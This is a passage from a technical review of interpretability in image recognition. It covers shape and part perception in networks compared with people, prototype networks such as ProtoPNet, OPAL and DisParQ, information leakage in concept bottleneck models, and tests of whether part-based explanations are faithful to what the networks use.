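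Lonnqvist and colleagues measured whether an observer uses the direction of the fragments by subtracting accuracy on dots from accuracy on segments. The difference is the observer's "integration bias". People were clearly more accurate with segments. Most networks had a smaller integration bias than people, and it tended to be larger in networks trained on more data (r = 0.59). Networks with a larger integration bias also did better on fragmented objects overall.

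To test cause and effect more directly, the researchers also trained small networks on both fragmented and ordinary pictures. These networks learned to use the direction of segments, and those trained with dots had a higher shape bias than a network trained specifically to favour shape. They became slightly worse at recognising colour photographs. So a network can learn from examples to connect a broken outline, without a programmed rule for continuity, though small networks apparently lose some accuracy on other images as a result.

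Lonnqvist and colleagues chose to compare accuracy rather than error consistency, which would have needed up to hundreds of trials at every level. GPT-4o's near-human score therefore doesn't show that it failed on the same objects as people.

### Keeping the parts and changing the arrangement

An observer can recognise an outline from a few distinctive pieces without registering how they are arranged, so researchers test sensitivity to arrangement by moving the pieces without changing them. Nicholas Baker and James Elder made "Frankensteins" by cutting silhouettes of objects in half horizontally, flipping the lower half and rejoining the two. York University's *Study even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* (2022) reports their conclusion that deep convolutional networks don't use the arrangement of a shape as people do. One weakness of the test, noted in the visual-anagram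 study, is that flipping half of a symmetrical object changes nothing.

Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2023), in *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify*, separated changes in the relations between an object's parts from other changes of shape. In Biederman's example of a cup and a pail, moving the cup's handle slightly along the side keeps the relation the same, while moving it to the top, as on a pail, changes the relation. When the researchers made controlled changes to objects, the number of changed relations best predicted people's responses, but convolutional networks were equally sensitive to every kind of change.

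Malhotra and colleagues then trained networks on objects that could be told apart only by the relations between their parts, but the networks did not become more sensitive to relations in general. The researchers concluded that learning to classify is not enough to produce human shape perception, and suggested that people are sensitive to relations because they interpret an image as a solid object in the world. They tested convolutional networks trained with category labels, and other kinds of training may give different results.

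Doshi and colleagues' 2024 study compared a network's internal features for an original picture with those for a changed version, so its measure doesn't depend on the network's answers. A good representation of shape should stay similar when the picture is moved, rotated or resized, and should change when its pieces are shuffled. The study's index is the similarity after the first kind of change minus the similarity after shuffling, and a perfect score is 1. Training a ResNet-50 on pictures with misleading textures raised its shape bias from 0.21 to 0.81 but its index only from 0.242 to 0.250, so a network can learn to ignore texture without learning much about how a shape's pieces are arranged.

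The visual-anagram study provides a stricter test. An image generator repeatedly adjusts 16 square patches so that they form one animal, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different animal, such as an elephant, in another. There are nine kinds of animal and 72 pairs, and a network solves a pair only if it names both animals correctly. Random guessing would solve about one pair.

| Network | Training | Pairs solved (of 72) |
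|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with text | 56 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images without labels | 44 |
| ViT-B/16 | images with category labels | 17 |
| ResNet-50 | images with category labels | 12 |
| BagNet-33 | images with category labels | 4 |

The best of the 86 networks did almost as well as people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. SigLIP ViT-B/16 and the ordinary ViT-B/16 are about equally accurate on ImageNet (75% and 76%), yet the first solved more than three times as many pairs. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network uses arrangement. The networks also learned from different collections of images, so the comparison can't show that training with text or without labels caused the difference.

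A network that solves the anagrams is unlikely to be relying on small details where two patches meet, even though rearranging the patches changes these borders. BagNet-33 works from small pieces of the image that can include a border but not a whole animal, and it did little better than chance.

Another experiment changed how information moves between patches in DINOv2, a transformer. The network solved far fewer pairs when each patch in a middle layer could receive information only from its close neighbours, but blocking those neighbours instead and leaving the more distant patches hardly changed the result. In a follow-up, *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the successful networks also preserve information about each patch's position into their deeper layers.

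Shape bias and the anagram score were only moderately correlated (r = 0.64). The anagram score better predicted a network's robustness to noise (r = 0.81, against 0.62 for shape bias) and how much the network relied on the object rather than the background (r = 0.76, against 0.32).

These results overturn the broader claim that networks can't use the arrangement of a whole object, but they don't show that any network uses relations between named parts. The patches are squares, so one may contain half an eye and some fur. A network could solve every anagram without representing that the eye is inside the head. The study leaves recognition by parts for future work.

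### Contour properties and human mistakes

Comparing errors can also show which readable properties people use. *Nonaccidental Properties Underlie Human Categorization of Complex Natural Scenes* (Walther and Shen, 2014) did this with line drawings of natural scenes. Walther and Shen measured the orientation, length and curvature of the contours, and the types and angles of the junctions where contours meet. A computer could use any of these properties to help distinguish six scene categories.

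The researchers then compared the computer's errors with those of people who had sorted scenes into the same categories. Only curvature and junctions contributed significantly to explaining human behaviour. A property can therefore be useful to a classifier even if people don't rely on it. This may be true of some relations in the interpretation model, since its developers kept many of them for improving the program's performance.

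Walther and Shen also shifted the contours at random, which disrupted the junctions, and people became less accurate. Shifting contours also changes other relations, such as whether two lines are close together, so this experiment alone doesn't show that people use junctions. Combined with the comparison of errors, it is reasonable evidence that they do. However, the drawings showed whole scenes, and the classifiers used contour statistics without naming any part.

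None of these studies measured error consistency for a model with named parts on a standard benchmark. The interpretation model matched people's average recognition gap on two kinds of minimal image, but two observers can have the same average gap and still fail on different images. Testing that model on model-vs-human would require new parts, relations and annotated pictures for each of the benchmark's 16 categories. The part-based networks trained to resist adversarial changes would be easier to test. Li and colleagues have already trained one that classifies all 1,000 ImageNet categories from a map of named parts, and the benchmark's categories are groups of these.

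## Parts that networks discover for themselves

Most systems that recognise objects from named parts need people to mark those parts in thousands of training pictures. Some researchers have tried to avoid this work by searching an ordinary trained network for filters that already respond to something people can name. Others have built networks that classify a new picture by comparing pieces of it with pieces the networks selected from the training pictures.

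### Looking for parts inside a trained network

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, described a way to label the units of a network, where a unit is one filter in one layer:

1. Run the network on a large set of photographs that already have labels for colours, textures, materials, scenes, objects and parts. There are 1,197 labels in all.
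2. Record how strongly the unit responds at every position, and find the level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. The positions above this level are its active area.
3. For each label, divide the area that is both active and labelled by the area that is either.
4. Give the unit the label with the highest result, if that is above 0.04.

The 0.04 threshold is low. If a unit's active area and the area labelled "aeroplane" each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 80 pixels is enough, because 80/1,920 is about 0.042. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best units shown reach only 0.30, and that only a small fraction of the units in ResNet, supposedly the most interpretable network tested, pass 0.04. However, low scores are partly a result of the method. If a label covers 5% of all pixels, a unit that is active on 0.5% of all pixels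 can't score much above 0.10, even if every active pixel has that label.

Zhou and colleagues also asked people whether the labels fit. Online workers first described what each unit in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early deep network, seemed to respond to, and other workers confirmed the description for 194 of the 256 units. Most of these responded to whole objects, and only 16 to parts. Workers were then shown a label for each of the 194 units with the image patches that activated it most strongly. They accepted the automatic label 71% of the time and the human description 91% of the time. Some of the difference may arise because the automatic labels had to come from a fixed list.

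To test whether single units match concepts better than combinations of units do, the researchers mixed the outputs of the 256 units into 256 new combinations, using a random rotation that loses no information. The number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. But a network retrained on the mixed outputs was almost as accurate as one retrained on the originals (51.7% and 51.9%), so a network can lose most of its interpretable units without becoming noticeably less accurate.

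A label shows what a unit responds to, but not whether the network uses that unit. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested this by switching off units in a network that classifies scenes. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, so the network did rely on them for this task. Without the 20 most important units, it fell to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene hardly changed.

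Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined units that earlier researchers had called object detectors and found them unreliable. The units missed many examples of the object, responded to many other things, or both. One common test uses only the 60 images that activate a unit most. If 50 of them show lamps, the unit counts as a lamp detector, even if it responds weakly to hundreds of other lamps.

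The two findings are compatible. Bau and colleagues report that one unit separates aeroplanes from other ImageNet pictures with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on aeroplanes and its accuracy on everything else. If both are 85.6%, the unit would flag about 84 other pictures for every aeroplane it found, because only two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are aeroplanes. A network can combine many such weak signals into a good decision, but a person who sees only that the "aeroplane unit" is active can't conclude that the picture probably shows an aeroplane.

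### Comparing a picture with prototypes

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, made the comparison with training pictures part of the decision itself. Their network, ProtoPNet, is the design that Rudin, one of its developers, offered as evidence that an image network can be readable without losing accuracy. It learns a set of prototypes, which are lists of numbers that each stand for a small patch of a training photograph. For 200 species of bird it has ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all. It classifies a photograph as follows:

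1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 deep convolutional features.
2. The program compares each prototype with each cell. It subtracts one list from the other, squares the differences and adds them up, which gives the squared distance d².
3. It converts the distances into similarities and keeps the highest of the 49 for each prototype:

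   s = max log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

The small constant ε prevents division by zero when the match is perfect. For each species, the network multiplies the 2,000 similarities by learned weights and adds the products. The softmax function turns the totals into probabilities. To explain its answer, the network shows the area of the new photograph that best matches a prototype next to the training patch for that prototype.

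In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. The formula gives squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31 for these scores. Training starts with a weight of 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. With only these two prototypes and the starting weights, the photograph would score 3.23 for clay-coloured sparrow (3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447) and −0.53 for Brewer's sparrow (1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954).

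Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together, so that every training photograph has a cell close to some prototype of its own species and no cell close to a prototype of another species. The second replaces each prototype with the features of the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species, so the displayed patch is the source of the prototype's numbers rather than an illustration chosen afterwards. The third adjusts the weights of the final sum.

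Nobody marks any parts, but the researchers cropped the photographs to hand-drawn boxes around the birds, so training used a little more than the species name.

### What makes two patches similar

When ProtoPNet shows two patches side by side, readers naturally assume that they match because of what looks alike. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption in two experiments on bird photographs.

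In one experiment, they took a photograph in which ProtoPNet had correctly matched a head prototype to the bird's head. To raise the prototype's similarity to a different part of the image, they changed the pixels by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, too little for a person to see. ProtoPNet then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach with a very high score, and still named the right species. Two patches can therefore be close in the network's features even though they look nothing alike.

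In the other experiment, which needed no deliberate attack, the researchers saved the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint traces of compression, and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. For a test picture of one of these species, the similarity to the best prototype was high for the compressed version and much lower for the original, although the two look almost the same to a person. The network had learned to use the compression as a clue. A user who saw two matching wings in the display would not have discovered this.

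The JPEG result is the more worrying of the two, because photographs from different sources and scans from different hospitals often differ in this way. Hoffmann and colleagues describe their work as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They found that training on altered pictures made ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate.

Even without noise or compression, a pair of patches is ambiguous. A match between two pelicans' beaks could depend on the orange colour, the shape of the beak or the white neck behind it. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to measure which of these matters. The program makes five altered copies of a picture. It shifts the hues in the first, weakens the colours in the second and lowers the contrast in the third.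 In the fourth, it bends shapes by shifting pixels along a wave. In the fifth, it removes texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps outlines. The importance of a property is the original similarity minus the similarity after the change, measured at the same place in the picture.

Suppose a patch scores 3.0 against a prototype, 2.9 after its hue is changed and 1.2 after its texture is removed. The importance of each property is the drop in score, which is 0.1 for hue and 1.8 for texture. To describe a prototype in general, the program averages these drops over all training pictures, giving more weight to pictures that resemble the prototype. Without this weighting, the many pictures that lack the prototype's part, such as a particular beak, would pull every average towards zero.

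One prototype came from a spotted catbird, a green bird with pale spots. ProtoPNet gave it a high similarity score with a patch from another species with different colours. Measurements suggested that the match depended on texture, contrast and shape, and hardly at all on hue, although a person might have taken the prototype to mean "green". The measurements came from changing the input, so they can correct guesses made from the display. They cover only the five properties that the researchers chose, and the changes overlap, since smoothing a wing can also weaken its edges. None of the five specifically tests for compression, although the smoothing might detect some of it.

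By 2025 there were dozens of variants of ProtoPNet. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers and found that the choice of prototypes was still the main problem. When each category has a fixed number of prototypes, many are near-duplicates. Some represent the background, because training rewards anything that separates the categories. People can delete these, but only if each prototype has one clear meaning. Using fewer prototypes makes a model easier to read but can make each one less specific.

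The survey also reports that Kim and colleagues compared people's similarity judgements with the similarity scores of prototype networks and found a clear mismatch. In one of their examples, a network scored pairs of patches that may look unrelated to a person at 0.960 to 0.993, out of a maximum of 1.

### Making discovered parts consistent

No single name fits a prototype that matches a beak in one picture and a branch in the next. Two systems from 2026 address this by making prototypes compete for each location in the picture.

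*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) reserves five maps for each category. At every position, a softmax across all the maps turns their responses into shares that add up to 1, so if one map gets 0.9, the others have only 0.1 between them. The program then records each map's highest share and where it occurred. Each category has a target vector, fixed during training, with equal values for its own maps and zeros elsewhere. The program scales the vector of highest shares to length 1 and chooses the category whose target is closest.

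With two categories and two maps per category, the target for the first category would be (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). A picture in which both of that category's parts were found might give (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), which is 0.14 from the target. If only one part was found, the list would be (1, 0, 0, 0), which is 0.77 from the target. Training towards this target therefore encourages the network to find all of a category's parts instead of relying on one. OPAL also needs only one stage of training. Its prototypes are fixed directions instead of copies of training patches, so the patches in its explanations are examples of what activates a map.

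*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) finds parts without category labels. It starts from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images that also did well on the visual anagrams, and keeps that network's weights fixed. For each picture, DisParQ selects 16 of its 1,024 prototypes, which all categories share, and assigns every position on a 32 by 32 grid to exactly one of the 16. It then gives each region a code that describes how the region differs from its prototype. One prototype may cover wheels in general, while the code records the kind of wheel. A small transformer is trained to reproduce DINOv2's summary of the picture from only the map of regions and their codes, and a linear classifier trained with category labels uses the reproduced summary.

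Training also encourages neighbouring positions with similar features to share a prototype, and regions to move with the picture when the program shifts or rotates it. Removing the rule about neighbours lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, but a score for how consistently each prototype covers the same part fell from 15 to 7. The same happened with OPAL on birds, where removing the competition and the selection of a single best position lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 85.0%, but consistency from 50.5 to 40.3 on a different scale, which runs from 0 to 100. As with the rotated units, accuracy is a weak measure of whether the parts make sense.

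This table compares each system with the unconstrained network on which it was built:

| Pictures | ConvNeXt-Tiny | OPAL | DINOv2 | DisParQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 84.2% | 85.6% | 90.4% | 89.4% |
| Cars | 87.8% | 90.3% | 93.2% | 91.0% |
| Dogs | 85.3% | 86.9% | 88.6% | 87.8% |
| Flowers | 95.6% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.7% | 76.1% | 83.4% | 83.2% |

Networks can now use readable parts with little or no loss of accuracy on these tests. OPAL matched or beat the ordinary network in 39 of 45 comparisons across nine networks and five image datasets. Some of its gains may be due to poorly trained baselines. Two larger versions of ConvNeXt did worse on birds and cars than the smallest one, which suggests that the shared training recipe didn't suit them.

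OPAL's consistency of 50.5 is well above ProtoPNet's 28.3. LucidPPN, a 2025 design, scored 71.2, but it used a separate network to find parts. On PartImageNet, an older dataset of labelled parts, DisParQ's parts were the most consistent among comparable systems but scored only 16.3 out of 100. Some of the shortfall comes from the dataset's labels, which count an animal's head as one part. In close-ups, DisParQ divided the head into snout, eyes, ears and fur. These finer divisions are closer to the parts that viewers named in the minimal images.

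Pardyl and colleagues asked 120 people to compare DisParQ with two other systems. PIP-Net is a prototype network from 2023, and CFM is a newer system that takes its concept names from a text vocabulary. For half of the questions, participants saw the patches that best matched one prototype and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly they all showed the same thing. DisParQ got the highest ratings overall, with its largest lead on birds. On PartImageNet, all three systems got similarly low ratings.

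For the other questions, participants saw such patches next to a new picture with four marked regions, and tried to pick the region the system had matched to the prototype. They could also answer "none of the above", so guessing would be right at most 25% of the time.

| Pictures | DisParQ | PIP-Net | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 65% | 64% | 50% |
| Cars | 73% | 64% | 57% |
| PartImageNet | 69% | 53% | 49% |
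| All | 69% | 60% | 52% |

These predictions are better evidence than the ratings because they can be checked against what the system did. People could usually predict where DisParQ would find a part, but they were wrong almost a third of the time, even though each prototype was among the four most important for some picture. The study didn't ask them to predict the category or explain why a region matched.

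### Discovered parts and hand-named parts

Letting a network discover parts avoids most of the labelling. OPAL needs only a category label for each picture, and DisParQ needs those labels only for its final classifier. But the reader has to look at patches from up to 1,024 prototypes and decide what each one means, whereas the interpretation model of a horse's head has eight named parts. Researchers still need marked parts to measure consistency, and of the five datasets in OPAL's main tests, only the bird dataset had them.

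Hand-named parts are more consistent than discovered ones because annotators have agreed on what counts as a mane before training begins. A program can still put the mane in the wrong place, but a reader can recognise the error. If a discovered prototype covers a beak in most pictures and a branch in one, it isn't clear whether the program made a mistake or the prototype stands for something beaks and branches have in common.

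DisParQ's codes pose a related problem because they have no names, yet they carry much of the information that separates one category from another. Removing them from a version trained on PartImageNet lowered accuracy by about 12 points. A reader can see that the system found a wheel, but has to work out from example pictures what the wheel's code means.

The largest difference is in the relations between parts. ProtoPNet and OPAL keep only the best match for each prototype, wherever it occurs. If the features stayed the same, a bird with its head and tail swapped would get the same score as a normal one. But each cell's features also depend on its surroundings, so they may contain some information about arrangement, though a reader can't see that information.

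DisParQ's transformer receives the position of every region, so it could use their arrangement. When Pardyl and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simple average over all positions, which preserves how much of the picture each prototype covers but not where, accuracy on PartImageNet fell by only 1.3 points. Either the arrangement of the regions adds little on these pictures, or DINOv2's features already contain most of what it would add. In both cases, the system does not report relations like "the eye lies inside the head" or "these two contours meet at the mouth", which the interpretation model tests explicitly.

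## What a part-based explanation shows and what it leaves out

A reader can follow more of the interpretation model's decision than of a prototype network's, but how much more depends on the step. For a picture of a horse's head, the steps compare as follows:

| Step | What a person can check | What is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| A network suggests "horse's head" | the suggestion itself | why the network made it |
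| The program picks ten candidates per part | where each candidate lies in the picture | the appearance scores that rank most regions and contours |
| It measures the relations | geometry, brightness and edge strength | whether two textures match |
| It searches for the best arrangement | whether the curve it chose is really the mane | whether an arrangement it never tried would score higher |
| A forest votes on the arrangement | each tree's questions and its vote | a short reason for the average |

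The clearest benefit of a part-based explanation is that a person can lay the chosen parts over the picture. If the program has drawn the mane along a fence, anyone can see the mistake without understanding the program. Caduff and colleagues used the same kind of check to trace a misclassified truck to a wrongly labelled load.

A person can also change one relation and see how the score changes. Suppose 170 of 200 trees accept an arrangement in which an edge links the two outlines at the mouth. When that entry is changed from 1 to 0, only 110 trees accept it. The score falls from 0.85 to 0.55, so the link mattered for this picture. The test is less reliable when two relations nearly always occur together. Some trees then check one and some check the other, so changing a single entry understates how much their shared information matters. Ben-Yosef and colleagues removed relations from the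 model in a similar way, but from all their examples at once. Their ranking of useful relations therefore describes the model in general and doesn't explain its decision about any one picture.

The last step of the vehicle classifier is easier to follow, because its 69 products add up exactly to a category's total, but the detector that finds the parts is hard to interpret. Some of those parts are "front of a bus" and "roof of a camper van". A network that can find these has nearly recognised the vehicle already, so the readable last step adds little to the decision. Caduff and colleagues call the system's explainability partial.

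Both systems also describe objects only in terms that people chose. A curve that viewers can see but can't name never enters the interpretation model. But an unnamed clue can still affect the result through a named part. For example, when deep convolutional features rank the candidates for a tie knot, a good match could come from the shape of the knot, the weave of the cloth or the shirt next to it, but the reader sees only the label "tie knot".

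### Scores that carry more than their names

Researchers call this problem information leakage: a score named after a part or property also carries other information. They have studied it mainly in concept bottleneck models, a design that Pang Wei Koh and others revived in 2020. In these models, a network first scores each concept in a named list, such as "has a curved beak", from 0 to 1. A second, usually simple, classifier then predicts the category from these scores alone. A user can read the scores, correct one that looks wrong, and see whether the prediction changes.

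Suppose two species of bird both have red wings. The network could learn to give "red wing" a score of 0.95 for one species and 0.80 for the other. The second classifier could then use the difference to tell the species apart, although a reader would take both scores to mean that the wing is red. Experiments by Anita Mahinpei, Marton Havasi and their colleagues showed that such scores can carry information about the category that is lost when they are rounded to 0 or 1. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one response, which is to pass only the rounded values to the second classifier.

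Leakage also interferes with corrections. A person who confirms that the wing is red sets that score to 1, but the second classifier has learned to use small differences between scores to predict the species. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that a correct edit can therefore make the prediction worse.

The standard test for these models is CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, usually with 112 named attributes. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the attributes that people had marked in each photograph. The best classifier named the right species only 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used concept models score above 70%. The gap is large, although 37.5% isn't a strict limit on how accurately the attributes can identify species, because only one worker marked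 each photograph and a network may detect gradations that a yes-or-no label misses.

To reduce noise in the training labels, researchers usually give every photograph of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so a bird can have the label "grey legs" in a photograph that hides its legs. These shared labels match the annotations for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, but standard concept models predict about 95% of the shared labels correctly. The models can't be detecting all of these attributes in the picture, so they must partly be recognising the species and inferring what it usually looks like.

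Saralajew and colleagues then limited the area of the photograph that could affect a concept score and tested how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the scores.

| Area available to each score | Concept labels correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

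Much of the information about the species therefore came from outside any one small area. Reduced leakage accounts for only part of the fall, because a small patch also misses genuine evidence, such as a pattern that covers the whole wing. Training the 33-pixel version to predict species and concepts together also added information, raising its species accuracy to 55%, but it predicted only 70.6% of the concept labels correctly.

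A small area doesn't guarantee that the network uses the right part. The 33-pixel network found its strongest evidence near the head for 80% of head concepts, but near the body for only 18% of body concepts. It often used the head instead, because a bird's head is a good clue to its species and all birds of a species shared the same labels. Training it on labels for individual photographs changed the figures to 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

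They also blurred the part that a concept refers to. In a concept embedding model, a popular variant that passes on a longer list of numbers for each concept, this lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034. Blurring a random area lowered it by half as much. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, so a user watching the scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

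Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga has argued that a model may need some leakage when its list of concepts is incomplete. A low leakage score also doesn't guarantee a good explanation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more information a predicted concept gives about the category than the concept's true value does. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and a design called ECBM scored 0.002, but ECBM's score was low because it predicts the category from the image rather than from its concepts.

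### Fixing which part a concept can use

Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, built the link between concepts and parts into the network. It works in four steps:

1. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, turns the photograph into features for a grid of 32 by 32 patches. Its weights stay fixed.
2. For each of 12 parts, such as the beak or the wing, the program calculates a weighted average of the patch features. The weights, called attention, show where it is looking.
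3. A fixed table assigns each of 293 concepts to one part, so the score for "black wing" comes from the wing's average alone. Another 19 concepts, about size and overall shape, use an average over the whole bird.
4. A weighted sum of the concept scores gives the species.

The table can't ensure that the "wing" average comes from the wing. To teach the network to take each average from the right part, Ramachandram used photographs in which people had marked each part's location, and varied the number of marked photographs.

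| Photographs with marked parts | Strongest attention on the right part | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| about 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| about 54 | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| 5,394 | 70.4% | 88.9% |

Marking the parts in a few dozen photographs was enough for most of the improvement, so the repair takes little work. Without any marked parts, the network almost never used the right region of the image, but it still classified 86.4% of the birds correctly.

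Some leakage remained. When Ramachandram trained the final classifier separately, so that the species labels couldn't shape the concept scores, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 77.1%, and a measure of how much the scores reveal about the species fell by about half. Randomly corrupting half the concepts nearly eliminated this version's accuracy but hardly affected the jointly trained one, whose exact scores apparently contained enough extra information to compensate.

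### How a whole object gets into one part

The fixed table controls which patches a concept uses, but not what the features of those patches contain. In a transformer such as DINOv3, each patch starts as a list of numbers that describes only its own pixels. Each layer then adds a weighted mixture of information from all the patches to every list. If the beak patch has a weight of 0.2 in the wing patch's mixture, the wing's list contains information about the beak after one layer, and after a dozen layers it can contain information about the whole bird. A map that highlights the wing therefore shows where the network read the features, but doesn't show which pixels they came from.

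Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured this effect. They trained simple classifiers to predict attributes from the features of one part at a time. If the features were local, the wing should predict the colour of the wing much better than the head does. The researchers compared ordinary features with features from a network that had kept the parts separate from the first layer. The table gives the advantage of the right part over the wrong ones, in average precision on a scale from 0 to 1, for DINOv3:

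| Pictures | Ordinary features | Parts kept separate |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.019 | 0.070 |
| Faces | 0.036 | 0.266 |

With ordinary features, the wrong part of a face predicted an attribute almost as well as the right part. For birds, the right part's advantage stayed small even with separate parts, probably because a bird's head and wing colours tend to go together, unlike face attributes such as smiling and wearing a hat.

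The problem could matter more in medicine. In a network specialised for chest X-rays, the area that best predicted a finding overlapped with the area radiologists had marked in 53% of cases on average. Keeping the parts separate raised this to 62%.

These results also limit the guarantee in Ramachandram's design, which uses DINOv3 features. The "black wing" score can't use the beak's average, but the wing's patches may already contain information about the beak.

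### Encoding each part alone

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, introduced a classifier that represents an object as a graph of separately encoded parts. A separate program, trained without part labels, first divides the object into six parts. The classifier's transformer then encodes each part with all other patches removed from its input, so they cannot affect that part's features. For each of the 15 pairs of parts, the last few layers also process the two parts together, producing separate features for the pair without changing those of the single parts.

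The program compares every part and every pair with a learned prototype for each category, and adds up the results. A part contributes

s · w · (cos − 1)

where cos is its similarity to the prototype (1 for a perfect match), w is the share of the object that it covers, and s is a learned constant. Suppose s is 20 and the wing covers 30% of the bird. A similarity of 0.9 to one species contributes 20 × 0.3 × (−0.1) = −0.6, and a similarity of 0.7 to another contributes −1.8. The wing therefore favours the first species by 1.2. Pairs contribute in much the same way, and the contributions add up exactly to the category's score.

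Tomczyk and colleagues also tested how much earlier part-based transformers depend on leakage, by encoding each of their parts alone. These are the accuracies on CUB:

| System | Information shared between parts | Parts encoded alone | Alone, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, transformer version | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
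| Isolated part graph | 92.6% | not applicable | 91.9% |

The middle column exaggerates the problem because these networks had never been trained on isolated parts. Retraining them is a fairer test. After retraining, PDiscoFormer recovered most of its accuracy, but the two prototype networks did not. The isolated part graph scored only 0.7 points lower than a version that shared information between parts. The part graph used a larger transformer than the other networks, but a version the size of PDiscoFormer still reached 90.7%.

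In another test, the researchers replaced a part's pixels with a uniform colour and measured how much of the evidence attributed to that part remained. Between 66% and 86% remained in five earlier part-based and prototype systems, compared with 6% in the isolated part graph. The researchers also compared each system's reported contribution for a part with the effect of removing that part from the picture. The rank correlation was 0.94 for the isolated part graph and at most 0.34 for the others.

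This is strong evidence that its explanations are faithful to the features it uses. But the program that outlines the parts takes the whole object as input, so the boundary of a wing can depend on what lies outside the wing. The parts also have no names, and the contribution of a pair, such as the head and the wing, doesn't show which relation between them was responsible for it.

### Random words in place of descriptions

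Some systems get their readable vocabulary from a language model. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with sentences such as "A photo of a waffle." In one extension, GPT-3 wrote descriptions of each category, such as "which has a round shape." The program added these to the sentence one at a time and averaged the match scores. This raised accuracy and seemed to explain the classification, since a user could see which descriptions matched best.

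*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) replaced GPT-3's descriptions with random words, such as "foot loud", and strings of random characters. Over eight datasets, CLIP's accuracy averaged 57.34% with the category names alone, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with the random text. Giving every category the same randomly chosen set of descriptions worked nearly as well, at 58.16%.

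The gain therefore seems to come mostly from averaging over many versions of a sentence, which gives a steadier estimate of what the category looks like. Accuracy fell when Roth and colleagues used only the best-matching description, although this should have been the most informative one. Still, adding the descriptions to a version that used random text and a general term such as "bird" or "food" raised its average from 59.47% to 60.21%.

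*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports the opposite experiment, which kept the descriptions and removed the category name. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 59.5% with both to 15.5% with the descriptions alone, while the name alone gave 55.3%. With 1,000 categories, 15.5% is far better than guessing, but most of the accuracy depended on the name. Descriptions written from a name can also be wrong for a particular picture, as when "red" and "ripe" count against every strawberry in a collection of sketches.

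A list of sensible descriptions with high scores is therefore weak evidence that a model used them. Replacing the descriptions with nonsense is an easy way to check this, and the check is worth repeating on newer models because these experiments used early versions of CLIP and GPT-3. In a comparable test, the interpretation model placed its parts much less accurately without the 11 added relations, which is evidence that it used them.

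### Removing parts and asking people

Removing a part from a photograph leaves a hole, and a network may react to the hole as well as to the missing part. Tomczyk and colleagues reduced this concern by repeating their test with blur and noise. FunnyBirds, a dataset that Robin Hesse, Simone Schaub-Meyer and Stefan Roth introduced in 2023, avoids the problem by using artificial birds with removable parts. Researchers can remove each part in turn, record how much the network's score drops, and compare the drops with the importance an explanation assigned to each part. If removing the beak lowers the score by 3 and removing the tail lowers it by 1, an explanation that ranks the tail first is wrong. To test a relation similarly, researchers would have to keep both parts and move one, for instance by placing the eye outside the head.

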